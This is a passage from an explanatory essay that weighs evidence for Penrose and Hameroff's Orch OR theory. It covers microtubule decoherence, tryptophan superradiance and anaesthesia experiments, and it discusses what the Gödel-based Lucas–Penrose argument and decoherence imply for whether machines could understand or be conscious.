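Hameroff and Penrose answer these calculations mainly with experimental results. The physicist Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group found that single microtubules respond strongly to electrical signals at particular frequencies, from kilohertz to gigahertz. At some of these frequencies, a microtubule's electrical resistance drops sharply, almost regardless of temperature or the microtubule's length. Hameroff and Penrose treat a resonance at 10 kilohertz as evidence of coherence lasting $10^{-4}$ seconds, so they consider the actin gel moot.

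But $10^{-4}$ seconds is the period of a 10-kilohertz oscillation, not a decoherence time. Classical objects such as guitar strings also resonate without being in a superposition. To measure a decoherence time, an experimenter has to prepare a superposition and watch its interference fade. The resonances might have a quantum origin, but observing them does not measure a decoherence time, and they come from isolated microtubules, not living neurons.

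More recent work concerns tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. Each tubulin contains eight tryptophans, close enough together to pass absorbed energy to one another. If several molecules share one excitation coherently, they can emit light faster than a single molecule, an effect called superradiance. In *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (2023), Babcock and colleagues calculated that superradiance in large tryptophan networks could survive at thermal equilibrium. They also found that assembled microtubules re-emit a larger share of the light they absorb than separate tubulins do, as expected with superradiance.

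In *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy*, Gassab and Craddock (2026) repeated the comparison with purified pig tubulin. At a wavelength of 280 nanometres, assembly into microtubules raised the re-emitted share by between 6 and 47 per cent, depending on how they corrected for scattered light. A wavelength of 295 nanometres is a better test of tryptophan because it excites it more selectively. There the result ranged from a fall of 59 per cent to a rise of 13 per cent, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

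Their simulations also show that the irregular shapes of real tubulins greatly weaken superradiance, and they predict a rise of only about 5 per cent. Gassab and Craddock acknowledge that ordinary changes in the tryptophans' surroundings could produce similar shifts. Both experiments compared the total light going in with the total coming out. Neither measured how quickly coherence was lost, and neither used neurons.

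Energy travels along microtubules. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment in which the excitation spread 6.6 nanometres in microtubules in solution. The anaesthetic etomidate reduced this distance to 5.6 nanometres, and isoflurane, another anaesthetic, reduced it to 5.8. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* presents the reduction as consistent with Orch OR.

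The original distance is longer than the standard theory of energy hopping predicts, so part of the process remains unexplained. But the distance is still less than the length of one tubulin, and energy can move between molecules without a lasting phase relation. The experimenters suggest that the anaesthetics change how strongly the protein's surroundings screen electric forces, which would also slow classical hopping.

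Xin (2026), in *Molecular Dynamics-Derived Coloured Noise Mediates Anderson Localisation and Environment-Assisted Transport*, examined how far an excitation can spread coherently within a tubulin. Xin simulated one tubulin in salt water at 310 kelvin, about 128,000 atoms in all, and tracked how the surroundings shift each tryptophan's energy. Water makes these energies fluctuate over picoseconds or less, while the protein's own movements shift them over nanoseconds. The slow shifts leave neighbouring tryptophans with mismatched energies, which mostly confines an excitation to a closely coupled pair. Earlier models treated the disturbance as noise without memory and predicted that the excitation would spread more evenly over all eight tryptophans. Although Xin's result comes from a simulation rather than a measurement, a pair of amino acids is far smaller than a billion tubulins.

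Photosynthetic proteins show quantum coherence at ordinary temperatures, and defenders of quantum brain theories often cite them. Adams and Petruccione (2019), in *Quantum effects in the brain*, conclude from such findings that decoherence may now be a weaker argument against Orch OR than other evidence. But the coherence seems too brief to support that conclusion. Xin cites a duration of at least 300 femtoseconds for a well-known photosynthetic protein at physiological temperature, and even the shortest time that Hameroff and Penrose allow is about 30,000 times longer. Photosynthesis does show that warm, wet matter can have some quantum coherence, but Tegmark's estimate of $10^{-13}$ seconds already allowed for that.

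New estimates for microtubules have not settled the matter. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) estimates coherence times of 1 to 100 femtoseconds and notes that these agree with the times in photosynthesis. *Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics*, which defends the quantum approach, argues that Tegmark ignored the brain's continuous energy supply, and cites evidence of collective excitations in microtubules that last 5 nanoseconds. However, a tryptophan that absorbs ultraviolet light normally keeps the energy for a few nanoseconds, so a long-lived excitation does not by itself imply a long-lived superposition. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) models the microtubule as a cavity in which forces between dipoles overcome thermal losses. Its conclusions depend on favourable conditions around the microtubule, and it does not measure those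 conditions in neurons.

Experiments on anaesthesia do use living brains. For *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues injected rats with a drug that enters the brain and stabilises microtubules, then gave them isoflurane and timed how long each could still turn over when placed on its back. Michael Wiest, whose laboratory did the experiment, reports in *Conscious active inference II* that the rats lasted 69 seconds longer on average after the drug than before it. This is a large effect, at 1.9 standard deviations. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a later study broadly replicated and extended the result with other drugs that act on microtubules.

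Khan and colleagues' result is evidence that microtubules influence anaesthesia, but they measured behaviour rather than coherence, so it is not evidence that microtubules do this through quantum states. A drug that stabilises microtubules could change a brain's response to isoflurane in classical ways, for example by altering the transport of supplies to synapses.

A correlation between potency and damping across many anaesthetics would be more telling. Anaesthetics that dissolve more readily in oil are more potent, and if they work by damping quantum effects in microtubules, the more potent ones should damp those effects more. *Quantum theories of consciousness* notes that so far only a computer model has shown such a correlation. Coherence could also, in principle, be measured directly. Adams and Petruccione point to two-dimensional electronic spectroscopy, which uses sequences of very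 short laser pulses and is an established method for studying photosynthetic proteins. Researchers could use it to look for the same oscillating signals in tubulin, with and without an anaesthetic, but nobody had tried this when Adams and Petruccione wrote in 2019.

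## What follows for the claim that machines lack something

Penrose went looking for quantum effects in the brain because he believes that people understand mathematics in a way no computer can. Orch OR is the last part of an argument that starts from logic:

1. Human mathematical understanding is not computable.
2. Known physics is computable, apart from chance.
3. The brain must therefore use some non-computable physics that nobody has yet described, and the likeliest place for it is the collapse of quantum states by gravity.
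4. Microtubules give the brain access to such collapses.
5. A digital computer only runs algorithms, so it cannot understand as people do.

Premise 2 makes an exception for chance because engineers can add a source of random numbers to a computer, and because random choices would not explain reliable insight.

Step 3 involves a guess even if the first two premises are true. The rule $t = \hbar/E$ gives the average time until a collapse, which a computer can easily calculate. The rule does not determine which alternative remains, and Penrose has no law for that selection. He expects a future theory to contain the non-computable element.

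### Gödel's theorem and the trustworthy mathematician

Premise 1 relies on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer could apply. For any such system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G(F)$ that amounts to "$F$ cannot prove this sentence". If $F$ is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then $G(F)$ is true and $F$ cannot prove it.

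In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a person can nevertheless see that $G(F)$ is true, so no formal system is equivalent to a human mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, the mind is not a computer and no machine could have all of a person's cognitive abilities. Penrose developed the argument in two books, the second being *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

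$F$ can prove that $G(F)$ is true if $F$ is consistent, but it cannot prove that it is consistent, so a person has an advantage over $F$ only if the person can tell that $F$ is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, objects that a system which captured all of someone's reasoning might be as complex as a brain, and nobody should expect to be able to tell whether such a system is consistent. Penrose argues in the book that one could check its axioms and rules one at a time, since people do not rely on rules they find dubious. But the system might be a simulation of a whole brain, which does not divide into self-evident axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such program into an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program.

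Chalmers takes another argument in *Shadows of the Mind* more seriously, because it doesn't require anyone to inspect $F$. A mathematician supposes "I am $F$", meaning that $F$ captures all her methods of proof. She trusts those methods, so on this supposition $F$ is sound (it proves only truths). If she adds "I am $F$" to the system, the enlarged system $F'$ is sound too, so $G(F')$ must be true. But $F'$ cannot prove $G(F')$, even though she has just derived it using only her own methods and the supposition, which are all that $F'$ contains. Penrose concludes that she is not $F$, whatever system $F$ is.

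According to Chalmers, who credits the idea to discussions with Daryl McCullough, the contradiction comes from the mathematician's trust in herself. Let $B(A)$ mean that a reasoner believes $A$. Assume that the reasoner can do arithmetic, draws simple logical conclusions and knows what it believes. One can then construct a sentence $G$ for which

$$G \leftrightarrow \neg B(G).$$

If the reasoner believed $G$, it would believe both that it believes $G$ and that it does not, because $G$ amounts to the claim that the reasoner does not believe $G$. If the reasoner is certain that its beliefs never contradict one another, it therefore concludes that it does not believe $G$. This conclusion is equivalent to $G$, so the reasoner now believes $G$ and has contradicted itself. No step assumes that the reasoner is a computer, so the contradiction is no evidence against computers in particular.

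Penrose (1996) answers that self-trust is harmless if one restricts what the reasoner can assert. He allows only statements that a particular computation never halts, such as the statement that a search for two cubes of positive whole numbers that add up to a third such cube never ends. He imagines a reasoner that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. This reasoner can trust itself without contradiction, because the troublesome $G$ is not one of the permitted statements.

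The answer works for that reasoner, but no program could do what the reasoner does. For a program that knows its own code, "I do not believe $G$" means that the program will never output $G$. This is a statement that a computation never halts, so the restriction does not exclude it, and the contradiction returns. So no program can be both sound and certain of its own soundness. Penrose infers that people are not programs. But one could just as well infer that people cannot be certain of their own soundness, and history supports this. Gottlob Frege had built arithmetic on axioms he trusted when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Penrose replies that he means an idealised mathematician. But an idealised mathematician does not need a physical mechanism, and the rest of his argument is about what real brains contain.

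Most logicians reject premise 1. Without it, Chalmers sees little reason to accept non-computable physics in the brain. Penrose says he has other strong motives. The conflict between superposition and general relativity is presumably one of them, but it is a reason to expect collapse, not to expect that collapse is non-computable.

AI systems have since helped to solve famous problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls it a milestone achieved by mathematicians and AI models together. Such results make it hard to cite difficult theorems as evidence for premise 1, since computers now do work that seemed to require deep understanding. They do not refute the premise, because Penrose's claim is about truths that lie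 beyond any one fixed system. If a theorem follows from standard axioms, a program could in principle find a proof by trying every sequence of steps. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from given axioms. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* discusses this limit, which the AI proofs have not removed. As far as anyone knows, people cannot decide this for every statement either, so the limit does not support Penrose. In FQxI's video *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, released in November 2026, Penrose still holds that consciousness goes beyond computable physics, but the conversation took place in 2024, so he was not responding to these proofs.

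### Decoherence acts before gravity

Rosa and Faber's criticism bears on premise 4, though they do not discuss Gödel's theorem. Microtubules are of no use to Penrose if the environment destroys a superposition before gravity can. Rosa and Faber illustrate this with small objects, quoting two gravitational collapse times from Penrose and two typical decoherence times from the decoherence literature.

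Penrose's collapse times are for water drops with diameters of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ centimetres, while the decoherence times are for systems with radii of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$ centimetres. The values marked "about" in the table are estimates for the missing sizes, which assume that each time varies as a power of the radius. The quoted figures imply that the collapse time falls as the fifth power of the radius and the decoherence time as the seventh.

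| Radius (micrometres) | Collapse by gravity (seconds) | Decoherence (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 300 | $10^{-9}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | about $10^{-14}$ |
| 5 | $10^{-6}$ | about $10^{-21}$ |
| 10 | about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-23}$ |

Decoherence is faster by a factor of at least $10^{11}$ at every size, so the mismatch doesn't affect the conclusion. A more serious weakness is that Rosa and Faber specify neither the surroundings nor the superposition separation. The comparison applies to ordinary unprotected matter, whereas Orch OR supposes that cells protect their microtubules. For the brain, the argument depends on the estimates for tubulin and on whether that protection exists.

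If it does not, the outcome of the collapse is random, and a computer with a source of random numbers could imitate that. Anyone who still accepted the first two premises would have to look for the non-computable process elsewhere in the brain.

### A conscious moment without gravity

Rosa and Faber instead propose a model in which some mechanism isolates part of the brain, and coherence grows there with the help of a Fröhlich process. When the coherent state reaches a critical size, its interaction with the surroundings becomes strong enough to destroy it, and this destruction is the conscious moment. Orch OR describes the same sequence, but in their model the critical size does not depend on the structure of spacetime.

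Rosa and Faber do not say what the critical size is or which quantity has to reach it. They suggest that a thermodynamic energy could replace the gravitational one in $t = \hbar/E$. The obvious candidate is $kT$, the typical thermal energy of a molecule, which gives about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ seconds at body temperature. That is thousands of times shorter than their own estimate for a tubulin dipole and leaves very little time for a computation.

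It is also unclear why there should be a threshold. Decoherence normally gets steadily faster as a superposition grows. For coherence to build up undisturbed and then vanish suddenly, something has to protect the system and then stop protecting it. Orch OR gives this role to the actin gel, which may be doubtful, while Rosa and Faber mention only "some mechanism".

Decoherence also leaves a list of possible results without selecting one. Rosa and Faber therefore need an extra assumption or must accept that all the results occur, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

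Decoherence happens everywhere, even to a grain in a jar of water, which presumably has no experiences. So the proposal needs a rule for which cases of decoherence are conscious, and a reason why they are. Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should produce consciousness any more than computation should. The same question applies to the destruction of those processes by the environment.

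### Why nothing non-computable is left

Rosa and Faber acknowledge that removing gravity from the Hameroff–Penrose model invalidates Penrose's non-algorithmic hypothesis. They do not explain this at length, but without gravitational collapse the model contains only ordinary quantum evolution and interaction with the surroundings, and a computer can calculate both to any desired accuracy.

A quantum state of $n$ tubulins, each with two possible shapes, is a list of $2^n$ complex numbers. The Schrödinger equation determines how these numbers change, so a program can update them in small steps. It can treat nearby ions as part of the same state, or represent their effect by shrinking the off-diagonal entries of the density matrix. If the process ends in a random outcome, the program calculates the probability of each outcome and uses a random number to pick one.

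Such a program would be too slow to be practical. Each extra tubulin doubles the list, and 300 tubulins would require more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. But computability concerns what an algorithm can do with unlimited time and memory, so speed doesn't matter. Quantum computers would also avoid most of the slowdown. If the brain were a quantum computer of the kind Rosa and Faber have in mind, a manufactured quantum computer could in principle do the same work.

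Their model is therefore much less ambitious than Penrose's, which ought to make it easier to test. If ions destroy coherence, changing the salt around a microtubule should alter how long coherence lasts but hardly alter the gravitational collapse time, $\hbar/E$. An experimenter could look for that difference in purified microtubules. Testing the link with consciousness would also require a predicted critical size, since almost any result would fit the model without one, and evidence that conscious moments stop when the coherent state fails to reach that size, for instance under anaesthesia.

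### The classical follow-up

Rosa and Faber promised details in later articles. In *Information Processing in Brain Microtubules* (2004), Faber, Portugal and Rosa instead treat microtubules almost entirely as classical processors. They model the tubulins as a lattice of electric dipoles. At about 200 kelvin the dipoles all point the same way, and at about 400 kelvin they are completely disordered. Between those temperatures, the lattice breaks up into domains, each with its own direction.

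Faber and colleagues use the lattice's Shannon entropy, which measures how many different states it is likely to be in, to calculate how much information it could store. The capacity is greatest near the transition between order and disorder, which one earlier model places at about 300 kelvin, close to body temperature. They also calculate how well domains could communicate through their electric fields. Communication beyond about a tenth of a micrometre requires frequencies of around $10^{12}$ hertz.

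But high entropy is weak evidence of a memory, because a jar of warm gas has high entropy too. Their calculation assumes thermal equilibrium, in which the dipoles fluctuate at random. To store anything, a cell would have to set the domains to a chosen pattern, maintain that pattern and read it later, and the calculation covers none of these steps.

Quantum mechanics is mentioned again only in a brief remark that the same frequencies fall in the range of the Fröhlich process and might help maintain coherence. If microtubules compute classically, simulating a brain could take far more computation than simulating its neurons and synapses. With about ten million tubulins per neuron, a brain has some $10^{18}$ of them. But the extra work is ordinary computation, which a digital computer could do if it were large and fast enough.

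### Tegmark and Stapp on the quantum brain

Tegmark has a further argument that does not depend on any estimate for microtubules. He assumes, as most neuroscientists do, that different patterns of neuron firing correspond to different perceptions. Even if some undiscovered part of the brain could stay coherent for a long time, it would have to communicate with neurons to contribute to conscious experience. Neurons lose coherence almost instantly, so the hidden part would lose its coherence as soon as it communicated with them. Tegmark concludes that consciousness cannot be quantum.

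The decoherence argument is persuasive against theories in which a conscious state remains coherent while a person experiences it, but less so against theories in which a quantum computation finishes before the neurons receive its result. A quantum computer also decoheres when someone reads its output, and nobody infers that the calculation was classical. Rosa and Faber can even use the argument to support their model, in which the loss of coherence is the conscious moment.

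The physicist Henry Stapp (2000) replied to Tegmark in a paper with the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*. Stapp's theory assumes that decoherence is extremely fast. (He gives Tegmark's figure as $10^{-23}$ seconds, though Tegmark's shortest time is $10^{-20}$.) The theory starts with calcium ions, which enter a nerve terminal through channels about a nanometre wide and can trigger the release of a neurotransmitter some 50 nanometres away. Confinement in such a narrow channel makes an ion's velocity uncertain. By the time the ion arrives, its position is uncertain by about its own width, so the terminal enters a superposition of releasing the neurotransmitter and not releasing it. Decoherence removes the interference between these alternatives but leaves both possible.

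Stapp then follows John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner in supposing that a conscious experience eliminates the alternatives that do not fit it. A person can choose to put a yes-or-no question to nature, such as whether the brain is in the state for a particular intention. Asking the same question repeatedly holds the brain in that state, through what physicists call the quantum Zeno effect. After a short interval $d$, the probability that a quantum system has left its state is roughly $(d/\tau)^2$, where $\tau$ is now the time the system would normally take to leave. Over a longer time $T$ there are $T/d$ questions, so the total probability of leaving is about

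$$\frac{T}{d}\left(\frac{d}{\tau}\right)^2 = \frac{Td}{\tau^2},$$

which shrinks as the questions become more frequent. Stapp identifies this with the effort of paying attention.

Stapp's theory does not escape decoherence as easily as he suggests. He argues that the effect survives because it does not rely on interference between the alternatives already on the list, but his calculation leaves out the environment between questions. The square in the formula arises because coherence between staying and leaving builds up during that interval. If the environment destroys this coherence much sooner, the probability of leaving grows in proportion to $d$ instead, and asking more often makes almost no difference.

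Stapp's theory has different consequences for machines than Penrose's does. Stapp assumes that only the brain's physical structure matters, and expects similar behaviour from other systems with a similar functional structure. Engineers might learn to exploit the effect. But in his theory no known law governs a person's choices to ask a question, so it leaves open whether a computer could simulate those choices.

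### What decoherence can and cannot settle

The claim that machines lack something can mean that consciousness needs non-computable physics, that it needs quantum coherence, or that a simulation of a brain would not be conscious. People often conflate these claims, partly because Penrose accepts all three.

The decoherence results bear most directly on theories that require quantum coherence. If a superposition of tubulins lasts $10^{-10}$ seconds, any theory that requires 25 milliseconds of coherence in tubulins is wrong. A theory that requires only a very brief period of coherence may survive, and one that requires none is unaffected.

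Decoherence calculations bear only indirectly on non-computable physics. They rule out microtubules, where Penrose located it, but a short decoherence time there does not refute his argument from Gödel or show that all physics is computable. Finding long-lived coherence there would not support non-computability either, because a computer can simulate ordinary coherent evolution. Decoherence affects how much computation a brain simulation needs much more than whether one is possible. Tegmark concludes that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with simulating the brain as a classical neural network.

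Whether the simulation would be conscious is a separate question. Chalmers distinguishes what it takes to simulate the brain's physical action, to produce awareness and to explain awareness. A computer could reproduce everything a brain does and still have no experiences if awareness depends on the brain's material or physical organisation. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) considers consciousness more likely to be a property of life than of computation. This case against conscious machines doesn't depend on quantum coherence or non-computable physics, so neither Tegmark's calculation nor Rosa and Faber's counts against it.
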